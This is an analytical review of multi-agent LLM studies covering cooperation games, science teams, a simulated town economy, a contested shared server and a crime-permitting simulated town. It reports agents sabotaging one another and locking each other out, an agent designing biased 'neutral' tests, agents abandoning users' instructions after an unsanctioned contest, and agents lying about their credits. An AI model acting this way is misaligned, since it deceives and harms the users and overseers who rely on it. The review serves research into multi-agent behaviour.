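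Even a selfish player does best to match the others in this game, so it is not a social dilemma. When everyone else chooses 10, for example, a player who drops to 9 saves one point of effort but loses two points of reward. Every common effort level from 0 to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, and only doubt about the others keeps a group from the best one. That doubt grows with group size. If each of the other nine players chooses either 10 or 0, choosing 10 makes sense only if there is at least an even chance that all nine choose 10, which requires each of them to be about 93 per cent reliable. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model without letting them communicate, and found that they often coordinated well in pairs but much less reliably in teams.

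The O-Ring production game is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Two teams of five workers share a pool of 200 units. Each worker withdraws up to 10 units and loses one point per unit. A team's output depends on the product of its members' withdrawals, so it is zero if any worker withdraws nothing. Output also shrinks as the pool empties. If both teams reach a minimum output, every worker receives 20 points. Otherwise, workers receive nothing and still lose the points for their withdrawals.

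| Choices of the ten players | Weakest-link payoff | O-Ring payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All choose 0 | 0 each | 0 each |
| All choose 5 | 5 each | −5 each |
| All choose 6 | 6 each | 14 each |
| All choose 10 | 10 each | 10 each |
| Nine choose 10, one chooses 0 | −10 for the nine, 0 for the other | −10 for the nine, 0 for the other |

In the O-Ring game, six is the best common choice, because both teams miss the minimum at five and any units above six are wasted. The first six units of a large withdrawal are effort that the team depends on, so the withdrawal is not simply greedy.

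The other four games are closer to ordinary social dilemmas. One is the common-pool game described earlier, and another adds a stage in which players can pay one token to take two from anyone who took too much. In the collective-risk game, the group has ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens. If it fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses their savings. In the public goods game, players divide ten tokens among themselves, their own group and a pool for everybody.

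### Writing a report on a shared budget

In the second part of the study, four teams of two or three agents worked one after another on a dataset. The first team described the data, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote the report but could not run code. The teams communicated mostly through files left for one another. All the agents in a simulation ran on the same language model. The four tasks covered anomalies, biomarkers, ecology and geospatial data. The data were synthetic, so Kumar and colleagues knew what a correct report should contain. The ecology report, for instance, should give the right number of species and mention an abrupt change in the ecosystem.

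All four teams shared one budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for the text the agents read and wrote. Depending on the condition, agents could see the whole group's spending, only their own team's, or none. They were told to be brief when 30 per cent of the money was left and to finish immediately at 15 per cent. If the money ran out before they finished, the report stayed incomplete.

GPT-5.4-mini scored each report on completeness (how many of seven standard sections have real content), quality (how rigorous the analysis is) and accuracy (how well the report matches the known facts about the data). A second AI judge's scores correlated strongly with these for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less for accuracy (0.59). Two human experts rated 50 reports, and GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

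The reports scored poorly on accuracy, the outcome a principal would care about most. The main judge gave them an average accuracy score of about 0.26 out of 1, so a report could have all seven sections and proper statistical tests and still be mostly wrong.

The budget also constrained the teams less than the design suggests. At the study's prices, a simulation with the median amount of text read and written would cost about 15 cents. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than $0.50, the smallest budget. In the April results, raising the budget from $0.50 to $10 changed each outcome by less than 0.01. Unlike the agents on the shared computing cluster, most of the science teams could finish without anyone holding back, so their results provide little evidence about restraint when money is short.

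### How the regression works

Kumar and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Their regression had two stages, which they fitted jointly.

The first stage adjusts for noise in the game scores. A model's average over 50 or more games is only an estimate of how it tends to play, so the method pulls uncertain averages towards the average for all models. Suppose the models' true weakest-link efforts have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. If one model averages 9 with a standard error of 1, the method weights the 9 and the 7 equally and estimates the model's true effort as 8. If the standard error were much smaller, the estimate would stay close to 9.

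In the second stage, the method fits

outcome = α + β × game scores + δ × ability + γ × conditions + chance.

The conditions are the task, the budget and its visibility, the team size and the type of prompt. The April version measured ability by tests of instruction-following and general knowledge, model size, and whether the model reasoned before answering. The revision added a mathematics test. These controls matter because a capable model might both play games well and write good reports, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

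The controls are imperfect. GPT-OSS-20B scored 30 per cent on instruction-following, far below the 55 per cent of a Qwen model about a thirtieth its size. The low score looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of ability. None of the controls measures how reliably a model uses software tools, which every team needed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* offers some independent support for treating cooperation as separate from ability. Its agents were instructed to maximise group revenue and lost nothing by helping, yet OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

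### Which game behaviour went with better reports

The table gives the April estimates, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Each estimate is the difference in an outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two models that score one standard deviation apart in a game and are equal in everything else.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.048 (0.036 to 0.060) | +0.091 (0.060 to 0.122) | +0.150 (0.079 to 0.218) |
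| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | −0.146 (−0.166 to −0.126) | −0.216 (−0.256 to −0.174) |
| Taking from the common pool | −0.022 (−0.044 to 0.001) | +0.827 (0.759 to 0.898) | +0.748 (0.609 to 0.890) |
| Taking from the common pool, with sanctions | −0.006 (−0.031 to 0.017) | −0.632 (−0.712 to −0.555) | −0.578 (−0.731 to −0.425) |

In the October revision, higher O-Ring withdrawals were still associated with worse results on all three outcomes, and taking more from the common pool was still associated with higher quality. Higher weakest-link effort was still associated with higher accuracy, but now with lower quality and completeness. The abstract's summary, that models which coordinate well in games write better reports on all three outcomes, fits the April estimates better than the October ones.

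The O-Ring result is the most consistent, but its meaning is unclear. The April paper explains it by saying that one "disengaged" team can stop the whole project, but in the game a disengaged worker withdraws nothing. If most models withdrew more than six units, the result means that wasteful models wrote worse reports. If most withdrew less, it means that models that put in more effort did worse. A straight-line regression can't represent a behaviour that is best at a middle value, so distance from six would have been a better predictor than the size of the withdrawal.

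Models that took more for themselves in the common-pool game wrote better reports, which goes against the usual view of restraint. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such models simply produce more at each stage. That is plausible when the budget is rarely tight, because a team can then write more without taking anything the others need.

Changing the prompt tests whether cooperative play causes better reports more directly than comparing models does. The researchers asked some agents to consider what the others were thinking, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In the games, this moved the models slightly closer to the best collective outcome. In the science teams, it improved completeness in the revised results, but not quality or accuracy, and it did not noticeably change how the teams passed files to one another. If cooperative play caused better reports, one would expect the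 prompt to improve them more broadly. However, its effect on play was small, so its effect on reports could have been too small to detect.

### Thousands of simulations, 41 models

The intervals in the table are very narrow, which may reflect the 17,388 simulations. But each model has only one score per game, however many reports it writes, so the sample for testing whether cooperative models write better reports is 41 models. The simulations can measure precisely how well a given model writes reports, but they add much less information about whether cooperative models write better ones.

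Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, described the same problem in research on wages. Economists used characteristics of the state where workers lived to explain their individual pay, and treated thousands of workers as thousands of independent tests of a difference between states, which could make the standard errors far too small. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same warning for grouped data in general.

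The usual remedy is to add a term for each group. Here the equation would become

outcome = α + β × game scores + δ × ability + γ × conditions + u + chance,

where u is whatever makes one model's reports better or worse for reasons that the other terms miss, such as skill with tools. The equation that Kumar and colleagues print has no u. In simulations with 100 groups of 100 observations, Ntani, Inskip and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, found that leaving it out overstates precision when a predictor varies more between groups than within them. Game scores vary only between groups.

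A standard formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives a rough idea of the error. The variance of an estimate grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of observations per model and ρ is the share of unexplained variation that observations from the same model have in common. The April regression had 1,462 observations from 34 models, or 43 per model. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the factor, so a ρ of only 0.1 makes it 2.3 times as wide.

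| ρ | Weakest-link effort and accuracy | O-Ring withdrawal and accuracy | O-Ring withdrawal and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 to 0.060 | −0.015 to −0.001 | −0.166 to −0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 to 0.075 | −0.024 to 0.008 | −0.192 to −0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 to 0.092 | −0.034 to 0.018 | −0.220 to −0.072 |
| 0.5 | −0.008 to 0.104 | −0.041 to 0.025 | −0.240 to −0.052 |

The link between O-Ring withdrawals and accuracy disappears at the first step. The link between weakest-link effort and accuracy lasts until ρ is somewhere above 0.3, and the link between O-Ring withdrawals and quality remains throughout. This correction assumes an ordinary regression with the same number of observations for each model, so it can only show which results are fragile.

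Even 41 overstates the number of independent models. Fifteen belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, and several pairs are the same model with reasoning on and off. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for corrections of this kind at about 50 groups. The models also contributed very unequal amounts of data. One small Granite model ran in 179 conditions, while Gemma 4 31B, among the strongest in the sample, ran in six.

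### Game scores that overlap

The two common-pool games involve nearly the same decision, yet their coefficients for quality in the April results are large and opposite. If the coefficients are taken literally, a model one standard deviation above average in the plain game and one below average in the game with sanctions would gain 0.827 + 0.632, or about 1.46, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model one standard deviation above average in both would gain about 0.20. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression has few cases that separate their effects, and small differences between models can produce huge coefficients of opposite sign.

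Kumar and colleagues think the contrast suggests that what matters is whether a model responds to the threat of punishment. They could test this directly by replacing the two scores with their difference in tokens. The large coefficients may reflect a real effect, but they are weak evidence as they stand.

Another, simpler reason the games may overlap is that the six scores could partly measure a habit of choosing high numbers. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, gave nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed about nine tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about one would have been enough. These models seem to have answered every question with a high number, which counts as perfect cooperation in the first game and complete selfishness in the second. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and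 Phi-4 took about half as much from the pool but also gave less effort.

Repeating a game does not remove this kind of error. Kumar and colleagues found that slightly rewording the instructions made no difference to play. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the scale of the payoffs, which should not affect a rational player, changed how often models cooperated. A model's score therefore depends partly on the particular numbers in the game, and the regression treats only the variation between repeated runs as noise.

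The April regression used six game scores and four measures of ability to explain differences among only 34 models. With that many predictors, it would also have appeared to explain some of the differences even if none of the predictors were relevant. Ten columns of random numbers would explain 30 per cent of them on average (10/33).

### Prediction without new models

A regression can fit the AI models used to estimate it and still predict poorly for a new one. The standard check is to leave out one model, fit the equation to the rest, predict the omitted model's results, and repeat this for every model. Neither the main analysis nor the appendices include such a test. The appendices report how much of the variation the equation explains, but only for the models used to fit it.

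The method also estimates both stages together, so a model's game score can move, within its margin of error, towards whatever value best fits the reports. Kumar and colleagues count this as an advantage because it uses all the data. But someone screening a new model would have only its game results, so the study should test predictions made from games alone. A check in the revised appendices avoids this problem by fixing the game scores first, but it still doesn't test the predictions on new models.

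The change between the April and October versions is the closest thing to a test on new data. Adding models, simulations and a mathematics control reversed two of the three weakest-link results, even though the April intervals for both had excluded zero by a wide margin. Such reversals would be expected if those intervals were too narrow. The O-Ring results kept their direction, which is some evidence for them, although the two versions share most of their models.

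A proper test would take little work, since the data already exist. It should leave out whole families of models, so that results from one Qwen model aren't used to predict another's, and compare predictions that use game scores with predictions from ability tests alone. If the games improved the predictions, they would be useful even without a causal explanation. About 20 repetitions give a fairly stable score. Kumar and colleagues estimate that this takes under 1,000 output tokens, whereas a single team simulation uses 33,000 to 668,000 tokens in total.

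For now, the study supports a match in direction for O-Ring withdrawals and, less certainly, for weakest-link effort and accuracy. It doesn't show that a user could predict how two unfamiliar models' reports would rank from their game scores.

### Where interests conflict

The agents in a science team all worked towards the same report, so a member who checked the data carefully helped everyone and harmed no one. But a price concession in the office market only moved money from one principal to another. Even a firmly established link between game scores and teamwork would therefore not imply that cooperative models get better or worse prices. It also would not show how agents behave when they serve different users, as on the computing cluster.

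The weakest-link game could still be relevant to the parts of a market where buyer and seller want the same thing. Both lose if one agent stops replying before they have settled the details, so a model that reliably does its part might complete more deals. The same reliability could also make it a better member of a cartel, since one seller who cuts the price can ruin the agreement for the others.

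How much such traits matter probably depends on the task. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) changed agents' personalities through their prompts and found that disagreeable agents did worse in open-ended collaboration and bargaining but hardly any worse in coding. This is better causal evidence than a comparison between models, because the underlying model stays the same.

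The 41 models include none of the Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini models that traded in the market experiments. Three of the 41 (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B) also acted as customers in Microsoft's simulated market, but three are too few to extend the regression to trade.

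## Long-running groups: a simulated town and a contested server

The agents in the science teams had a common task, knew who their teammates were and stopped once they had finished the report. Groups that run for days or weeks may have no common task, and their members may have to find out who else is there and what goals the others have. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates such a group, a town of 100 agents on the real street map of Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal.

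### More tourists, same wages

The town has 762 businesses, and their menus list 3,981 items. Each agent has a wallet, a bank account and 19 tools, including ones for moving around, buying food, working a shift, inviting someone to talk and writing notes to itself. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and wages. Because money enters and leaves only through recorded accounts for tourists and the government, the researchers could trace every rupee. They ran the town 91 times, mostly for two simulated weeks. Qwen3.8-27B controlled the agents in 73 runs and GPT-OSS-20B in the other 18.

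In one comparison, which used only Qwen, the researchers raised tourist arrivals from one every two hours to six an hour. The table gives average results over two weeks.

| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any transactions | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
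| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.19 |

The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be chance. Owners changed the prices of only about a dozen items in either case. Wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue because revenue rose while wages changed little. Tourists spent about 1,046,000 rupees more and revenue rose by about 1,048,000, so residents' spending hardly changed.

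### How a sale can succeed and the signal fail

Suppose a café sells tea for 100 rupees and pays its waiter 450 rupees a shift. On a quiet day it serves five customers and takes 500 rupees, so wages are 90 per cent of revenue. When tourists come, it serves 23 customers and takes 2,300 rupees, so the same wage is only about 20 per cent. Every transaction succeeds on both days, because the customers get their tea and the waiter gets paid.

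In a textbook economy, the owner would notice the crowd and charge 120, and a busy rival might offer the waiter 600. The waiter would then have more to spend in other shops. Each of these steps requires someone to change a price or wage even though their current transactions are going smoothly. The town's agents rarely did this. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.

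It is less clear that the owners made a mistake. Prices rise mainly when goods are scarce, and residents' attempts to buy things failed about 13 per cent of the time whether there were few tourists or many. If the café never runs out of tea and one waiter can serve 23 customers as easily as five, extra customers create no shortage and the owner has no need to compete for staff. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the menus to be sticky, and that they can't separate the effect of this from the agents' reluctance to change prices. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but have not tried it. If wages rose after a reminder alone, the agents' lack of initiative would be the likely reason they had not risen before.

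Higher wages might not have spread the money much further. In another nine runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen days later, these agents had 96.7 per cent of it left. They had spent 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. People typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall, but studies of people often run longer and cover a wider choice of goods. Agents that mainly buy food may have little use for extra money once they have enough to eat.

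### Wealth rankings over longer runs

After two weeks, the agents were in almost the same order of wealth as at the start, with an average rank correlation of 0.964 across nine runs (1 would mean no change in order). The average fell to 0.832 in four 12-week runs, each of which had a lower correlation than any of the two-week runs. If run length made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 715. The correlation was 0.752 after 26 weeks, but this figure is much less certain because it comes from a single run.

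The researchers conclude that a two-week study would wrongly describe the distribution of wealth as fixed. But such a study could instead treat its result as a rate of change. If the rankings kept changing at the rate of the first two weeks, the correlation would be about 0.80 after 12 weeks (0.964 to the sixth power) and 0.62 after 26. The actual rankings changed somewhat more slowly, so the later changes need not have had a new cause.

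### What the town says about cooperation

Replacing Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B changed every outcome in the comparison. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, for example, and 62 per cent more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. These changes went in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. But GPT-OSS-20B's economic actions failed more than twice as often as Qwen's, so the differences may reflect mistakes more than different attitudes to money.

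Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy. The test had only six pairs of runs, and the agents had little shared history to remember, so this result does not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that long records reduce cooperation. At least about 95 per cent of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited the number of conversations per agent. Attempts to leave a conversation almost always failed too. The agents kept sending invitations even after thousands of identical error messages.

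The study has no measure of cooperation to compare with a game score. Owners could have raised wages out of generosity or prices out of greed, but hardly any changed prices and total wages barely moved. A generosity score would therefore have helped little in predicting what happened to the tourists' money.

### Three agents on one server

Anthropic created a much more direct conflict in the report that also describes its price-fixing experiment. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and an instruction to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared computer in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The assignments were incompatible, and no agent initially knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

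All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs. In some runs, the agents eventually realised that the others were also following instructions. They then often apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a person to decide.

Anthropic sorts the runs into four outcomes. A run ends by force if one agent locks the others out, by passivity if all but one refuse to continue, and by truce if all three agree on a resolution. The rest are unsettled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each model had 120 runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

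Runs that ended in a truce were not always peaceful. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more considerate and can use force sooner.

A truce does not necessarily serve the users either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to find which language performed best. One Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and described its plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The losing agents then gave up their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a contest. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, so it is only an example of what a truce can involve, whereas the 98 per cent figure comes from repeated measurement.

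### The server as a game of chicken

A simplified version of the conflict has two agents, each of which either persists or stops and asks a person. Suppose a user values the requested language at 3, a fair decision by a person at 2, a working program in the wrong language at 1 and an unusable server at 0. The first number in each cell is the value to agent A's user.

| | B persists | B stops |
|---|---|---|
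| A persists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A stops | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A does better by persisting if B stops, but by stopping if B persists. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by defecting in both cases. Economists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

Affonso included two versions of the game of chicken in a group of four games about risk. In this group, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 for risk-taking on a scale from 0 to 1. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were among the 20, their scores would have suggested that they usually back down. On the server, these two kept escalating more often than the other models.

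### When the first move looks hostile

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were also among the most cooperative models in Affonso's repeated games, where they played something close to tit-for-tat. This reciprocity may help explain the fights. In the games, agents know from the rules that there is another player, and they can see its past moves. On the server, an agent may first learn of another agent when it finds its work damaged. The damage looks like a defection even if the other agent did not know anyone else was there.

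Suppose two copies of Opus 4.6 respond only to each other's last move, cooperating at Affonso's rates of 92.8 per cent after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after a defection. If c is the chance that each cooperates in one round, the chance in the next round is

0.928c + 0.045(1 − c).

If both players cooperate in round one, this formula gives a cooperation rate of 59 per cent in round ten. If both defect, it gives 26 per cent, even though their dispositions are the same. A model that cooperates readily with a known partner can therefore still get into a long fight if it mistakes an accident for an attack.

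But failure to recognise the other agents cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game together for 12 hours. These agents knew about one another, shared a forum and had compatible goals. Yet in groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Agents can't do this when three of them have to rewrite the same program.

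Anthropic suggests that a truce requires agents to consider how the others see the situation and to be willing to stop and defer to a person. Another of its experiments tests part of the first ability. Four agents each held some facts that the others lacked, and had to combine them to make the right choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, while groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. Mythos 5 did well both at using what others know and at ending conflicts, but it is also more capable in many other ways.

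Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the server experiment and telling the agents about one another at the start. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 then made truces, their main problem would be recognizing other agents, whereas if they still fought, it would be their unwillingness to stop. Affonso has no scores for Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models, so we can't tell from the games whether the models that made peace were already more cooperative.

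### Five worlds of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used models from several developers and allows a closer comparison, because Affonso tested three of its four models. It put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days in real time. The agents had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. They could write laws and vote on them. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. The study ran five of these worlds. In four, all ten agents ran on the same model, and the fifth mixed the four models.

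The table combines the results with Affonso's cooperation rates. The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by Emergence AI, which built the platform. The last column counts lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed using the town's records.

| World | Cooperation rate in games (%) | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 70 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
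| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | not tested | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| Mixed | – | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cooperative of these models in the games and committed no crimes. But GPT-5 Mini, which nearly always defected in the games, committed far fewer crimes than Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Mini's agents had less time to commit crimes because they all died within seven days, but they also broke the rules in only 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 5.3 per cent for Gemini. They died because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Cooperating and defecting take equally little effort in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas an agent in the town has to go and find someone to rob, so a passive agent can seem selfish in the game but do little harm in the town.

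The Claude world also had the most confirmed deceptions. Its agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when they still had some on record. The high cooperation rate did not prevent agents from exploiting one another's trust. The count does not establish that Claude was the most deceptive model, because the researchers counted the same lie to five agents as five deceptions, and Grok's four cases in a world that lasted about four days amount to a similar daily rate.

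The instructions encouraged some of the conflict. Agents were told they could gain influence through physical dominance, although violence was a crime, and the "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict. Every world had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between models, but they may have made crime more common than it would be in ordinary use.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general character stayed the same across runs, but they give detailed results for only one run of each. The ten agents in a world also influenced one another, so each world is closer to one observation than to ten.

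### The same model in different company

In the mixed world, Grok's agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in the Grok-only world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. But Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world, and agents in some of the other roles had taken part in the first fights in the Grok-only world.

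The agents' roles or personal histories seem to matter as well. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown of the mixed world (the company's total is 352). The third committed three, a far lower rate than theirs even after adjusting for its lower activity.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues think this might reflect growing restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died by then. In the Gemini world, where every agent survived, crimes kept accumulating until the end, which fits the earlier prediction that cooperation declines after the first defections. The Mythos 5 agents on the server do not fit that prediction, because they began with sabotage and ended by cooperating under truces.

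Emergence AI presents the Claude agents in the mixed world as having learned coercion from the others. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. Kade targeted only the agent that had harmed it, so the acts look more like retaliation than a general change of norms. They were also only three of Kade's 4,122 actions, whereas Sonnet 4.6 in Affonso's games answered about 96 per cent of defections with a defection. Players in those games can only cooperate or defect, but Kade could also complain to the police, propose a law or do something unrelated.

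## Why group outcomes depart from individual game scores

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in games and, consistent with that, committed no crimes in its simulated town, but copies of it usually fought when they had to share a server. Four explanations for such gaps between game scores and group behaviour have some experimental support. Copies of one model may all make the same choice when the group needs them to make different ones. Agents may fail to help one another even when they would lose nothing by helping, which social dilemma games do not test. The simulation may cause the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agents. Finally, games may be weak predictors of behaviour elsewhere, even for people.

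### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one computing job and a choice of two servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could do six jobs and server B two, and any requests beyond those limits failed. All the agents received the same prompt, which included a record of a job that server A had just completed. They could not communicate, and each had instructions to get its own job done.

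If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs done is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The most the group can do is eight. Suppose each agent independently picks A with probability 0.75.

| Agents choosing A | Jobs done | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 7 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 8 | 30.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 3 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 1.0% |

The average is about 7.4 jobs, which is also the most that nine agents can average if they choose independently and all have the same probability of picking A. If the nine instead always move together, to A three times out of four and to B otherwise, they complete 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 jobs on average. Each agent picks A equally often in both cases, so a score that records only how often an agent makes a choice, such as a cooperation rate, is the same for both groups.

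In the experiment, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Moving to B would also have raised the group's total, so selfishness doesn't explain why the agents chose A.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts. The table gives the average number of jobs done for the two models that responded to the numbers.

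| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol sent 74 per cent of its requests to A when the group shared a number and 73 per cent when the numbers differed, so its results are close to the 5 and 7.4 calculated above. This is unusually clear evidence for the first explanation, because individual behaviour was nearly the same and only the way the individual choices combined changed.

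Other remedies were less reliable. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing made no difference to Haiku, which chose A every time. A rule sending agents with a number below 0.22 to B raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many Luna agents with higher numbers also went to B.

Choosing alike is not always harmful. When only six jobs were waiting, or when the agents had a second round, Haiku's unanimous choice of A did no harm. In some games similarity even helps. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared how similar pairs of models were internally with how well they played together. Complete similarity, compared with none, corresponded to 30 to 35 per cent higher assets in a public good game and 58 to 88 per cent more correct answers in a word-guessing game. Copies of one model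 should therefore do well at tasks that reward matching choices, but badly when they need to spread out.

Agents can also waste capacity when they don't all make the same choice. Without numbers, Gemini's agents spread out across the servers, but they favored the smaller one and completed only about five jobs.

### Two roads and a warning

An earlier experiment by the same researchers included people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents commute for 60 days on two identical roads. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip lasts

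20 + 80n/N minutes,

so everyone needs 60 minutes if the group splits evenly. The agents' average depended heavily on the daily traffic message.

| Message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 per cent settled on one road and left the other almost empty, apparently because each expected the others to go there. When the split was 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Few did, even in runs extended to 100 days.

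Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes per trip, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, but 98 of the 100 GPT agents that saw the warning followed the tip less than one day in ten. Variety also helped the agents. Their average trip took 71 minutes when all 20 in a group saw the travel times, 65 when five saw the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 saw the warning.

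In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road. Their travel times averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The agents did even worse without people, at about 96 minutes, so this wasn't exploitation in the sense used here. But a commuter who let an agent choose the route would have had a much longer trip than one who chose it themselves.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned first, averaging 70 to 75 minutes. But more reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding. Agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road when given only the tip. Every prompt also asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which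 may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

The explanation that the agents are copies that think alike works best where they receive the same information. It can't fully account for what happened on the shared computing cluster, where many agents did nothing even though each had a different user with different needs.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, most of which other agents hold. An agent can request a piece, send a copy of one, or submit a finished task. The sender keeps the original, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

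An agent can request what it needs in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that always requested, sent and submitted finished 204 tasks. Groups running on o3 finished 34, and groups running on o3-mini finished 103.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, software answered every request. The table shows the tasks completed by seven of the eight models, as a percentage of the program's total.

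| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
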